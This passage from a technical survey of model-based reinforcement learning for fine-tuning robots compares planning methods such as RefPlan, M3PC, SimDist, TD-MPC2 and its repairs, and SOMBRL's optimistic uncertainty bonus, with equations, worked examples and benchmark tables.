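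$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_i w_{ij}\,a^i, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\kappa R_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(\kappa R_{kj})}$$

where $R_{ij}$ is the predicted return of sequence $i$ if $m_j$ is correct, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the best sequences dominate. This is an MPPI plan for each possible environment, averaged over all of them.

For example, a robot on an unknown floor should push off with a force of 0.8 if the floor grips and 0.2 if it is icy. If both are equally likely, the average is 0.5. After a few slips, the agent may raise its estimated probability of ice to 90%, which lowers the average to 0.26. The agent adapts this way within a single episode, without changing its network weights. But if half of the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, the average plan runs into it. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that sampling one plan may work better in such cases.

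In tests on simulated robots, policies trained on good data were started from states in a random dataset, and RefPlan did better than LOOP, the planner from Sikchi and colleagues, in seven of nine combinations. For a walker trained with CQL, the policy scored 65 alone, 86 with LOOP and 93 with RefPlan. Over the standard benchmark, RefPlan improved the original policies by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP. RefPlan uses up to 16 times as many samples, but LOOP still fell short when given 16 times its usual number. The difference was small on most datasets, apart from one Walker dataset where LOOP scored 83 and RefPlan 94.

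RefPlan still subtracts a penalty for the ensemble's variance, as LOOP does. It also doesn't explore on purpose, because each simulated plan keeps the same $m_j$ throughout, so the planner gives an action no credit for showing which $m_j$ is right. All the tests were offline, so they don't show whether averaging would escape the lock-in during fine-tuning. Averaging would at least let a promising but uncertain grasp influence the plan when some plausible environments favour it.

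### Planning with a masked trajectory model

FOWM keeps its policy, dynamics and value networks separate. *M3PC* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one transformer, the type of network behind language models, for all three. The transformer is trained to fill in hidden parts of recorded trajectories of states, actions, rewards and future returns. It then acts as a policy when the actions are hidden and as a dynamics model when the future states are hidden, and it predicts rewards and returns when those are hidden.

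M3PC uses these abilities in turn. It samples 625 action sequences from the network's own action distribution, predicts the states and rewards that follow, and scores each sequence by

$$U = (1-\eta)\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\eta^n G_n + \eta^N G_N$$

where $G_n$ adds up the predicted rewards for $n$ steps and then uses the predicted return from there on. With $\eta = 0.6$, the estimate for the current step has a weight of 40%, the next 24% and the one after 14%, so an error far into the plan has little effect. Offline, the agent executes an average of the candidates weighted by score. During fine-tuning it draws one candidate at random with the same weights, so it tries mostly good actions but not always the same ones.

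Wen and colleagues do not penalise uncertainty. Sampling from the learned action distribution keeps most plans near the data, and they require that distribution to keep a minimum level of variety during training. Without this minimum, the average score after fine-tuning fell from 88.5 to 83.6. In an experiment on Hopper, planned exploration collected many more high-return trajectories than adding random noise to the actions.

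Over six simulated robot datasets, 200,000 online steps raised M3PC's average score from 71.6 to 88.5. IQL barely changed, from 66.8 to 67.6, and ODT, which also models whole trajectories, rose from 62.9 to 70.5. After 100,000 steps, M3PC had reached 76.8, behind the model-free PEX at 80.2, and its score on one Walker dataset had dropped from 86.4 to 74.9. M3PC's advantage over model-free methods therefore depends on the number of online steps and on which methods it is compared with.

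M3PC also reached goals outside its data, without further training. Given a goal state, the network fills in the states that lead to it and then the actions that connect them. A simulated walker did the splits, although its thigh joint had never reached that angle in the data. A running robot flipped onto its back through intermediate states that were not in the data. M3PC usually failed when it used the goal state directly, without first filling in a path.

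Wen and colleagues did much of the planning in these demonstrations themselves. The network can plan only a few steps ahead, so they drew up a rough trajectory for each movement and gave the network closely spaced goals along it. The network had to find actions that followed the path, but it did not have to discover that doing the splits would earn a high reward, which is the harder part during fine-tuning. On a real robot arm that picks up cans, M3PC succeeded in 70% of attempts and the older sequence method DT in 50%, again after offline training alone.

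### Fine-tuning only the dynamics

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses planning to fine-tune real robots without an uncertainty penalty. Its method, SimDist, has the same parts as TD-MPC but gets its offline data from a simulator. SimDist trains an expert there, then generates trajectories that deliberately include weaker policies and bursts of random actions. For a four-legged robot, this gave about 100 million transitions with many mistakes and recoveries, so the planner has fewer unfamiliar regions to exploit.

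On the real robot, SimDist freezes the encoder, reward and value networks and trains only the dynamics on new data. A simulator gets friction wrong, but value estimates learned in it should still rank a peg near its hole above one on the floor. The estimates don't need to be exact, as long as they rank real states correctly. Training the dynamics is supervised learning, so even a failed attempt provides useful data without reward labels.

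Levy and colleagues tested the four-legged robot on a slippery slope and on soft foam, with 15 attempts per method on each and about half an hour of real data:

| Surface | SimDist before fine-tuning | SimDist after | IQL after | RLPD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | 0 of 15 | **14 of 15** | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Foam | 5 of 15 | **15 of 15** | 6 of 15 | not tested |

RLPD made the robot too unstable on the foam to evaluate. Before fine-tuning, SimDist's model predicted that the robot's feet would grip the slope. Afterwards it predicted that they would slip, and the planner chose different steps.

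When Levy and colleagues also let the value function learn during real-world training, as FOWM does, the robot lost what it had learned in simulation. This suggests that a good value function is worth protecting when real data are scarce. It does not show that FOWM's own training is unstable, because FOWM pretrains on real data and protects its values by using only recorded actions. Freezing the value function can also limit final performance, since the planner stops improving once the values no longer distinguish good attempts from better ones.

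The method also requires a simulator that covers the relevant mistakes. In simulated peg-insertion tests, SimDist succeeded 90% of the time when trained on the full dataset, 10% on expert trajectories alone, and 6% on a tenth of the data.

When the data covers less, a planner can limit the actions it considers instead of penalising them afterwards. *Back on Track* (2026) samples candidates around the action of an existing robot policy, because implausible actions lead to model errors that the search would exploit. Its planner steers the robot back to states from which the existing policy can finish the task, rather than looking for a better way to do it. The model is learned partly from play data, in which the robot tries a wide range of actions.

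Driving is a harder case because some of the unfamiliar actions worth learning about cause crashes. *SAFER* (2026) argues that staying where the model is reliable prevents any improvement beyond the data, while exploring optimistically in a car leads to failures. It instead deliberately creates failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and keeps refitting the model on the states the planner reaches.

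## TD-MPC2: value errors caused by a planner's own data

FOWM's planner looks five steps ahead and relies on a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. A more accurate dynamics model does not correct mistakes in the value function. Planning can even preserve them, as Lin and colleagues found in TD-MPC2, the 2023 successor to the algorithm that FOWM builds on. TD-MPC2's planner chooses much better actions than its learned policy, but its value function estimates the learned policy's returns, so the agent rarely tries the actions that the value function overvalues.

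The agents learned online from scratch for 2 million steps, with no offline dataset. The same problem can arise in fine-tuning whenever a planner collects the data and the value function estimates the returns of a different policy. The errors could be smaller there, because a run of 50,000 steps gives them less time to build up, or larger, because offline training may already have inflated the initial values. The 2026 follow-up experiments also used online training, so they don't measure the effect in fine-tuning either.

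### Two policies in one agent

TD-MPC2 can choose an action in two ways. Its learned policy $\pi$ proposes one directly. Its planner, written $\pi_H$, searches much as FOWM's does, but only three steps ahead and without the penalty for uncertainty. The planner controls the robot, but the value function learns from the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(z', \pi(z'))$$

in which the policy chooses the next action. $Q$ therefore estimates what the robot would earn if the policy took over. Putting the planner's choice into the target would mean running the planner for all 256 transitions in every training batch. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this prohibitively expensive.

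Suppose a humanoid robot is leaning forward and its policy would lunge. The Q-function values the lunge at 100, but the true return would be 40 because the robot would fall two steps later. The planner simulates the lunge, predicts the fall and takes an ordinary step worth 70 instead. That is the right decision, but the robot never tries the lunge, so the data contains no real example of it failing. The target for the previous state still uses the estimate of 100, and training passes the error back to earlier states. A perfect dynamics model would make this worse, since the planner would then avoid the lunge every time.

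An agent without a planner would soon correct the estimate by lunging.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a graph of six states, two of which end the episode. One end state gives a reward of 10, the best return available. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the other gives 5 but the value function estimates 12. From a start on the left, the route to the overvalued end state passes through a state with a reward of −5. A planner with one step of lookahead compares 10 with 12 − 5 = 7 and goes to the better end state. It gets the best possible return, and the wrong estimate stays at 12. From a start on the right, neither route has a penalty, so the planner compares 10 with 12, goes to the overvalued end state and gets 5.

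An agent that simply moved toward the highest estimated value would have visited the overvalued end from the left and corrected the estimate at once. In the graph, planning only delays the correction until the agent starts on the right. In a larger problem, the planner may never visit the low-reward regions where a poorly trained policy would go.

### The measured errors

To measure the errors, Lin and colleagues let TD-MPC2's policy act alone for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted return with the value function's estimate at the starting states. They averaged the results over three seeds:

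| Task | Numbers in each action | Value error | Estimate divided by real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand | 4 | 15% | 1.2 |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% | 22.6 |
| Humanoid sliding (walking over slopes) | 61 | 746% | 8.5 |

Starting states show the problem at its worst, because errors from later in the episode accumulate there. The percentages are also large partly because the policy earns so little by itself. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, split the error relative to the planner's return into two parts:

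$$\hat V - V^{\pi_H} = \big[\hat V - V^{\pi}\big] + \big[V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_H}\big]$$

In the lunge example this is 100 − 70 = (100 − 40) + (40 − 70), or 30 = 60 − 30. The table measures only the first term, 100 − 40. The second term, 40 − 70, is negative whenever the planner beats the policy, so it cancels some of the overestimate.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) trained their own TD-MPC2 agents and tested them with and without the planner. The policy alone scored 8 on humanoid running and 14 on slopes, while the planner scored 136 and 237, about 17 times as much on both tasks. If that ratio also held for Lin and colleagues' agents, their value estimates would be about a third above the planner's return on running but only half of it on slopes. This comparison is rough because it applies a ratio of whole-episode scores to discounted values from different training runs.

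But Chang and colleagues also found overestimates when they compared TD-MPC2's values with the planner's own return. The values remained far too high on the five tasks where the policy alone did better than the planner.

### How the errors could accumulate

A theorem of Lin and colleagues describes how the gap between planner and policy can grow during training. Let $\delta_k$ be the largest difference between their returns, over all states, after round $k$ of training, and let $\epsilon_k$ be the largest value error. Then

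$$\delta_k \le A\,\delta_{k-1} + B\,\epsilon_{k-1} + \frac{2C+\epsilon_p}{1-\gamma^H}, \qquad A = \frac{1+\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}, \quad B = \frac{2(\gamma+\gamma^H)}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^H)}$$

$C$ and $\epsilon_p$ are the compounded model error and the search error from the H-step bound. The terms with $A$ and $B$ carry over the gap and the value error from the round before. The idea is that a planner far ahead of its policy collects data unlike the policy's behaviour. Value errors then go uncorrected, which holds the policy back further. At a discount of 0.99, the bound multiplies the carried-over terms by these factors:

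| | H = 1 | H = 3 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the previous gap | 199 | 66 | 20 |
| Factor on the previous value error | 39,600 | 13,200 | 3,960 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, returns can't differ by more than 100, so at $H = 3$ the bound is uninformative once the previous gap exceeds about 1.5. An upper bound also doesn't prove that the gap grows. Lin and colleagues call the bound quite loose, but still conclude from it that a large gap is expected.

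A second theorem shows that a gap in returns implies a difference in actions. With the same numbers, a gap of 50 guarantees only that the two action distributions differ by 0.0025 in some state, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. So the case for a self-reinforcing loop depends on experiments. One experiment, on humanoid running, supports the role of the horizon. A planner with a one-step horizon had value errors that grew almost linearly for 2 million steps. With a three-step horizon, the errors grew faster at first and then slowed down.

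### Keeping the policy near the planner's data

The repair, TD-M(PC)², changes only how the policy learns. It stores the planner's action distribution $\mu$ with every transition and trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + \beta\log\mu(a|s)\big]$$

The $\alpha$ term rewards varied actions, as in soft actor-critic. The $\beta$ term penalises actions the planner would be unlikely to take. If the planner's distribution for one torque has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a policy torque of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 4.5 at the default $\beta$ of 1. The policy then proposes actions that appear in the data, so the targets use values that real transitions can correct.

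The planner itself stays unconstrained. Lin and colleagues argue that keeping the planner near the policy, as LOOP does, harms exploration. They also leave the policy constraint off until the Q-values pass a threshold, because constraining the policy too early sometimes stopped the agent from learning. On one humanoid task, the Q-values took about 100,000 steps to pass the threshold, twice PTGOOD's whole budget, though a pretrained agent might pass it from the start.

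After 2 million steps, TD-M(PC)² had more than twice TD-MPC2's average return on a set of humanoid locomotion tasks with 61-dimensional actions. On seven easier tasks, it was slightly better on average. It improved returns substantially on three dog tasks and made little difference on humanoids with 21-dimensional actions. The overestimates shrank on all four tasks in the first table.

The strength of the constraint hardly mattered. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 gave similar results on two tasks, and a policy trained only to imitate the planner, without Q-values, did nearly as well. This suggests that the planner finds most of the better actions and the policy mainly needs to stay close to it.

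### Adding a planner to an agent that worked without one

Chang and colleagues independently tested the repair and proposed a different one. They started from MR.Q, which trains a dynamics model only to learn useful features and chooses actions with its policy. Adding TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q lowered returns on 16 of 17 tasks, although MR.Q's model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. Adding the planner also made the value estimates much too high on nearly every task.

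Their method, MRS.Q, keeps the planner but trains ten Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate, both in the training target and when scoring plans. These are average scores after a million steps, with ten seeds per task. The Gym column, a set of standard simulated robots, is relative to an older algorithm, and the other columns are returns divided by 1,000:

| Method | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
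|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MR.Q, no planner | 1.46 | **0.84** | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with a planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | **1.54** | 0.81 | **0.59** | **0.58** |

TD-M(PC)² again doubled TD-MPC2's score on humanoids with hands, but it scored slightly lower than TD-MPC2 on humanoids without hands. Chang and colleagues suggest that a planner's actions change too quickly during training to be a good target for the policy.

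Like RAVL, MRS.Q uses the lowest of its value estimates. This gives unfamiliar states lower values, which discourages plans that would lead to new data.

### When the planner's data corrects values

Spieler and Behnke repeated the value measurement on Dog-Run and found smaller errors. TD-MPC2's values were too high early in training but too low by the end, so TD-MPC2 does not steadily overestimate values on every task.

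They then tested what the planner's data adds. They took a strong policy from BMPC, a method that trains its policy to imitate the planner, and had two TD-MPC2 agents estimate the value of that policy's episodes. The agent trained without a planner gave nearly the same low value to every episode, apparently because its training data contained no behaviour that good. The agent trained with the planner also underestimated the values, but by much less, and it was quite accurate on the episodes with lower returns.

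Spieler and Behnke credit the planner's random samples, which explore regions the policy would not reach. The test doesn't isolate the samples, since removing the planner also removes the lookahead. But results from their own planner fit the explanation. That planner refines five action sequences from the policy by following the gradient of their predicted return, and it adds no random ones. When they used it to train on high-dimensional tasks, it did worse than the sampling planner.

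These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. In the lunge example, the agent would learn the value of an ordinary step from the planner's data but would still overvalue the lunge.

Penalizing disagreement among the Q-functions did not reliably help. When Spieler and Behnke added such a penalty to trained TD-MPC2 agents, the average score over eight humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. Their penalty multiplies the average Q-value by the spread, so it is a hundred times larger on a task where both are ten times larger, which may explain the drop.

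### Changing the targets, the plan scores and the policy together

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that keeping the policy near the planner fixes only one part of the loop. Their method, PL-MPC, adds three changes to TD-M(PC)²:

- The value target uses up to three recorded rewards before it relies on an estimated value. If the sampled sequence ends sooner, the learned model supplies the rest.
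- The planner subtracts a penalty from the value of a plan's last state when the Q-functions disagree more than usual.
- The policy also imitates the planner's executed actions, with more weight on episodes that earned high returns. These weights come from real returns, so an inflated Q-value cannot affect them.

PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and a lower one on five. On humanoid running it fell from 852 to 658. The largest gains came on two tasks that TD-M(PC)² had not solved, balancing on an unstable board and running over hurdles. Removing one change at a time gave these returns, averaged over three seeds:

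| Version | Unstable board | Hurdles |
|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 98 ± 18 | 199 ± 13 |
| PL-MPC | **387 ± 255** | 466 ± 200 |
| Without the longer targets | 186 ± 51 | **530 ± 275** |
| Without the penalty | 206 ± 63 | 296 ± 21 |
| Without the weighted imitation | 272 ± 221 | 231 ± 72 |

With spreads this large, the order of the variants is uncertain. Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not compare the values with real returns, so the gains may not come from more accurate values. The longer target probably does little to remove a value error directly, because at a discount of 0.99 the value estimate at its end still has a weight of 97%.

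Policies trained in simulation also controlled a real arm that fits a wrench over a nut. PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 attempts and TD-M(PC)² in 19, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Planners that leave the policy on purpose

A planner that seeks unfamiliar actions widens the gap between its own behaviour and the policy's. Its value function may then overvalue actions that the policy prefers but the planner never executes, and undervalue states that only the planner can handle. Suppose the planner can bring a robot into mid-stride and keep it running for a return of 70, but the policy would fall there and earn 10. A value of 10 is correct for the policy, but a planner that relies on it will avoid that state.

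PTGOOD avoids part of this problem because it does not score plans with Q-values. Its synthetic rollouts also follow the policy from real states, so the training data include the policy's own actions with model-predicted outcomes. A value error can persist if the model is also wrong about those outcomes. FOWM trains its values only on recorded actions, which keeps untested policy actions out of its targets but leaves it unable to value better, untried actions.

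Training the policy to imitate the planner should reduce both errors if the policy can represent what the planner does. Like RefPlan's averaged plans, a policy with a single Gaussian distribution blends alternative routes into one that may not work. Ye and Elsheikh replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which can represent several separate choices. On humanoid running, their method's value error relative to the planner's return was about 7% after 2 million steps, compared with 76% for BMPC and 29% for BOOM, another method that imitates the planner with a Gaussian policy.

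A policy that imitates an exploring planner would also learn the actions that failed. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) suggests a remedy, which is to rerun the planner on stored states to get fresh targets for the policy, with the option of penalising uncertain plans in those reruns. An agent could then explore freely when it acts and train its policy only on actions whose outcomes it can predict well, though this remains untested in offline-to-online fine-tuning.

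A simpler check is to run the policy without the planner for a few episodes and compare its return with the value estimate at the start of each episode. The difference would show how large the error is, and the episodes would supply the real transitions needed to correct it.

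## SOMBRL: adding model uncertainty to the planned reward

FOWM subtracts uncertainty from a plan's predicted reward, and PTGOOD looks for unfamiliar actions without scoring reward. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) instead add the uncertainty to the reward in *SOMBRL* (scalable and optimistic model-based reinforcement learning). They prove that, under certain assumptions, the resulting score is at least as high as the real return, so an agent that maximises it is optimistic about what it does not yet know. Their agents learn online, without an offline dataset.

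### Planning with a model that may be wrong

The five networks in the earlier lunge example predicted speeds of 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. Their average is 1.1 and their standard deviation about 0.67. If reward equals speed and all five networks predict 1.2 for a shuffle, the choice depends on the planning rule:

| Rule | Score of the lunge | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy planning | 1.1, the average | Shuffle |
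| Thompson sampling | The prediction of one network, drawn at random | Lunge in 40% of draws |
| Optimising over all plausible models | 1.77, one standard deviation above the average | Lunge |
| SOMBRL with λ = 1 | 1.1 + 0.67 | Lunge |

MBPO and the planner of Chua and colleagues plan greedily and explore only through randomness in their actions, which fails when exploratory actions are penalized. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) tested this in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* on a pendulum that earns a reward only once it has swung up. Without a penalty for applying torque, every method solved the task. With a moderate penalty, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes. When they doubled the penalty, only their optimistic planner still swung the pendulum up. The other agents left it hanging because the average predicted reward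 no longer outweighed the penalty.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible model at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were correct. It has good theoretical guarantees, but drawing a function from a distribution over dynamics is often intractable, so developers usually pick one network from an ensemble. Curi and colleagues found that this explored too little. Their explanation is that different networks may be optimistic in different regions. If network 2 predicts a good push-off and network 5 predicts a good landing, no single network predicts a high reward for the full stride.

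The remaining rule searches for the best policy and the most favourable model together:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\; J(\pi, f) \quad \text{with } |f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a) \text{ everywhere}$$

Here $J(\pi,f)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if the dynamics are $f$, $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ its epistemic uncertainty and $\beta$ the width of the plausible range. Nobody can search over all such functions directly, so Curi and colleagues rewrite the next state as

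$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad \eta \in [-1,1]^{d_s}$$

The planner chooses $\eta$ as if it were another action the robot could take. For the lunge with $\beta = 1$, setting $\eta$ to 1 gives a speed of 1.77 and setting it to −1 gives 0.43. Curi and colleagues call these variables hallucinated controls. The agent executes only the real action $a$, and any ordinary planner can solve the enlarged problem. Their method, H-UCRL, learned faster than greedy planning and Thompson sampling on HalfCheetah, even without an action penalty. On two robot-arm tasks with informative rewards, all three did equally well.

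This scheme needs an extra control for each of the $d_s$ numbers in the state. A simulated humanoid with 21 motors and 67 state numbers then has 88 controls, so a 20-step plan grows from 420 numbers to 1,760. Honda notes that the samples a random search needs grow exponentially with the count of numbers in the plan. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) compares against a version that needs less computation, which draws several random values of $\eta$ at each step and keeps the predicted state with the highest immediate reward. This version misses favorable outcomes whose reward comes only later.

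### SOMBRL's objective

SOMBRL simulates the average prediction and moves the optimism into the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\right], \qquad s_{t+1} = \mu(s_t,a_t) + w_t$$

$T$ is the length of an episode, $w_t$ is random noise and $\|\sigma\|$ combines the uncertainties of all the state variables into one number. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent plans greedily, and with a very large $\lambda$ it ignores the task and explores.

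This bonus and the hallucinated controls can give the lunge the same score for a single step. The two methods diverge at the next step, when H-UCRL continues the simulation from a speed of 1.77 and SOMBRL from 1.1. If only a fast robot can clear a gap and collect a large reward, SOMBRL never simulates that reward. Its bonus has to be large enough to make up for all the good outcomes that the average prediction leaves out.

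### Why the sum is an upper limit on the real return

The proof compares one policy $\pi$ in the mean model $\mu$ and in the real environment $f$.

1. Simulate the first few steps in the mean model and let the real environment take over from there. Moving the changeover one step later alters only one transition. The difference between the two returns is therefore a sum of single-transition effects:

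$$J(\pi,\mu) - J(\pi,f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} J_{t+1}(s'_{t+1}) - J_{t+1}(\hat s_{t+1})\right]$$

The model produces $s'_{t+1}$ from the simulated state $s'_t$, and the real environment produces $\hat s_{t+1}$ from the same state. $J_{t+1}$ is the real return over the remaining steps.

2. Limit the effect of one transition. Both next states are Gaussian with the same noise, of standard deviation $\sigma_w$, but have different centres. If the centres are close compared with the noise, the two distributions nearly coincide. The expected future return, which is at most $R_{\max}T$, can then differ by no more than $R_{\max}T\,\|f-\mu\|/\sigma_w$.

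3. Replace the unknown error with the measured uncertainty. If the model is calibrated, the error in each state number is at most $\beta\sigma$. Sukhija and colleagues use the looser limit $\|f-\mu\| \le (1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta\,\|\sigma\|$.

4. Add up the steps:

$$|J(\pi,f) - J(\pi,\mu)| \le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\right], \qquad \lambda = C\,T\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_s})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

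   where $C$ is the larger of the maximum reward and the maximum uncertainty. The simulated return plus the bonus is therefore at least the real return.

5. Apply this to the best possible policy $\pi^*$. Its score is at least its real return, and the policy SOMBRL chooses has the highest score of all. So the chosen policy's score is at least as high as the best return anyone could achieve.

The real return in an episode then falls short of the best possible return by at most $(2\lambda + \lambda^2)$ times the model's uncertainty along the path the agent actually took. An agent that falls far short has therefore visited places where the model was very uncertain. The same inequality also implies that the real return is at least the simulated return minus $\lambda$ times the uncertainty, which is the guarantee behind penalised planning.

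The proof uses a very large $\lambda$. For a 12-dimensional state, 100 steps per episode, noise of 0.1, $\beta = 2$ and $C = 1$, $\lambda$ is about 8,900, so an uncertainty of 0.01 adds 89 to the score of a step whose reward is at most 1. An agent with this setting would mostly ignore the task reward for a long time. Sukhija and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ in their Gaussian-process experiments and at most 0.5 on a real car, so the proof does not guarantee that the agents they tested were optimistic.

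### The regret theorem

Sukhija and colleagues also limit the regret, summed over $N$ episodes. They prove that, with high probability,

$$R_N = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n)\big] \le \mathcal{O}\big(\Gamma_N^{3/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

$\Gamma_N$ measures the most that $N$ episodes could reveal about the dynamics. For many smooth functions it grows more slowly than any positive power of $N$, so the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. H-UCRL's comparable bound grows exponentially with episode length, partly because its planner can combine favorable outcomes that no smooth environment could produce together.

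The theorem has these conditions:

- The dynamics are continuous, and a Gaussian process can represent them with bounded complexity. A Gaussian process predicts a mean and an uncertainty for each input from its similarity to recorded inputs. Under this condition its uncertainty is provably calibrated.
- The agent knows the reward function, and rewards stay between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The noise is Gaussian and has the same variance in every state.
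- The agent finds the policy with the highest score, not merely a good one.

The rate matters only for very long training. For a car with 12 state numbers and 2 controls, $\Gamma_N$ grows like $(\log N)^{15}$ with the most common smooth kernel. If each episode's return lies between 0 and 1, the agent's total regret over $N$ episodes can never exceed $N$. With every hidden constant set to 1, the theorem's bound stays below $N$ only after about $10^{108}$ episodes.

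### What fails for an ensemble trained on narrow data

Calibration is the condition that matters most in fine-tuning, and an ensemble trained on stumbles is likely to violate it. Neural networks have no built-in tendency to become uncertain again as inputs move away from their data, as a Gaussian process does. If all five networks wrongly predict that a push-off ends in a fall, the uncertainty is near zero, the score is low, and the agent never finds out that the push-off would have worked.

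Curi and colleagues note that neural networks are not calibrated in general and that developers can recalibrate them, but recalibration requires real transitions to compare with the predictions. Held-out transitions from the offline dataset would show whether the uncertainty is right for stumbling, but they would be little help in checking it for push-offs.

The other conditions also fail for a walking robot. Contact with the ground makes its dynamics almost discontinuous, and ice makes the noise vary from place to place. A robot that judges its success from camera images may also have to learn the reward, in which case its reward predictions need calibrated uncertainty too.

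One partial remedy is to train the networks to be suitably uncertain where data are missing. Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) do this with a crude physics simulator in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*. They run the simulator with many plausible settings, add random smooth deviations to account for the physics it omits, and train the networks to match the resulting spread of predictions at inputs sampled across the whole state-action space. Real transitions then override the simulator wherever they exist. With little data, this method predicted the motion of a real car much more accurately than the alternatives, and with more data the methods' accuracy converged. An agent with a narrow offline dataset could use the same method if a simulator is available, even a poor one.

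### The experiments

SOMBRL used Gaussian-process models on two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill. It planned with iCEM, a more sample-efficient variant of the cross-entropy method, and achieved higher returns than greedy planning, the planner of Chua and colleagues, and H-UCRL. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's lower returns to its harder optimisation problem.

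For larger tasks, Sukhija and colleagues added the bonus to two existing agents, MBPO and Dreamer, which trains a policy on rollouts in a compressed model of camera images. Both agents learn a policy and a value function from reward plus bonus, and neither searches over action sequences when it acts. The MBPO version did best on all the tasks in the main comparison, including a humanoid whose state has 67 numbers. It also solved hill-climbing and pole-balancing tasks with rare rewards, where the greedy versions failed. With Dreamer, the bonus made no difference on most tasks, but it helped clearly on Finger Spin, a simulated finger that spins an object, and on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored. When they penalized large actions on two tasks, plain Dreamer failed and the version with the bonus did not. On two other tasks, including a reaching task with a small target,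 plain Dreamer learned faster, probably because the bonus was larger than necessary.

The radio-controlled car is the only test on hardware. It has to drift into a parking position. A motion-capture system tracks the car, and the controller sends 30 commands a second. Commands take about 80 milliseconds to reach the car, so the state includes the last three actions. Sukhija and colleagues used the model and set-up of Rothfuss and colleagues but made the reward sparser, so the car received a reward only near its target. They lowered $\lambda$ linearly from 0.5 in the first episode to 0 in the tenth, and from then on the agent planned greedily.

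The optimistic agent learned to park within 20 episodes on the real car. The same agent without the bonus succeeded in one attempt out of five, and in the others it ended up not moving. In simulation, the two did equally well with the original, denser reward, but the optimistic agent outperformed the other as the reward became sparser. The car had no offline dataset, but its model had already learned roughly how cars move from the simulator.

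The bonus adds little computing time, and the Gaussian-process version is much cheaper than searching over hallucinated controls:

| Setting | Compared with | Time without SOMBRL | Time with SOMBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, Gaussian process | H-UCRL | 90 min | 30 min |
| Hill climbing, Gaussian process | H-UCRL | 31.5 min | 13.8 min |
| MBPO, per 100,000 steps | MBPO with one network | 9.6 min | 13.7 min |
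| Dreamer, per 100,000 steps | Plain Dreamer | 42.2 min | 46.3 min |

Most of the extra time goes into training five networks. An agent that already has an ensemble for other reasons would pay less.

### What a planner gains over a model-free bonus

A model-free agent with a reward bonus learns that a state was unfamiliar only after reaching it. The visit makes the state more familiar, but the bonus has already entered the value function and keeps drawing the agent back. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) calls this retrospective novelty. A planner can compute its model's uncertainty about a state the agent has never visited, and can steer toward that state before taking any real steps.

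The planner's bonus also tracks the model's current uncertainty. Suppose a bonus of 2 per step attracts the robot to a new gait, and the uncertainty then disappears because the model has learned the gait. With a discount of 0.99, a value function trained on the bonus may include up to 200 from it, which takes many updates to remove. In a five-step plan, the bonus adds at most about 10 to the score and disappears as soon as the ensemble has been retrained.

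Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, tested the model-free counterpart. They train an ensemble of dynamics models only to compute the bonus $I(s,a)$, which then becomes part of the value:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha_1\log\pi(a|s) + \alpha_2\,I(s,a)\big]$$

They point out that the bonus changes as data arrive, but that treating it as a fixed reward works well in practice. The MBPO version of SOMBRL needed fewer real steps than this method, particularly on the humanoid tasks. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from looking ahead, because the model only predicts the next state for a recorded state and action. The agent therefore sees at most one step beyond the data, and it also benefits from the extra training transitions.

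### Whether a pretrained value function survives

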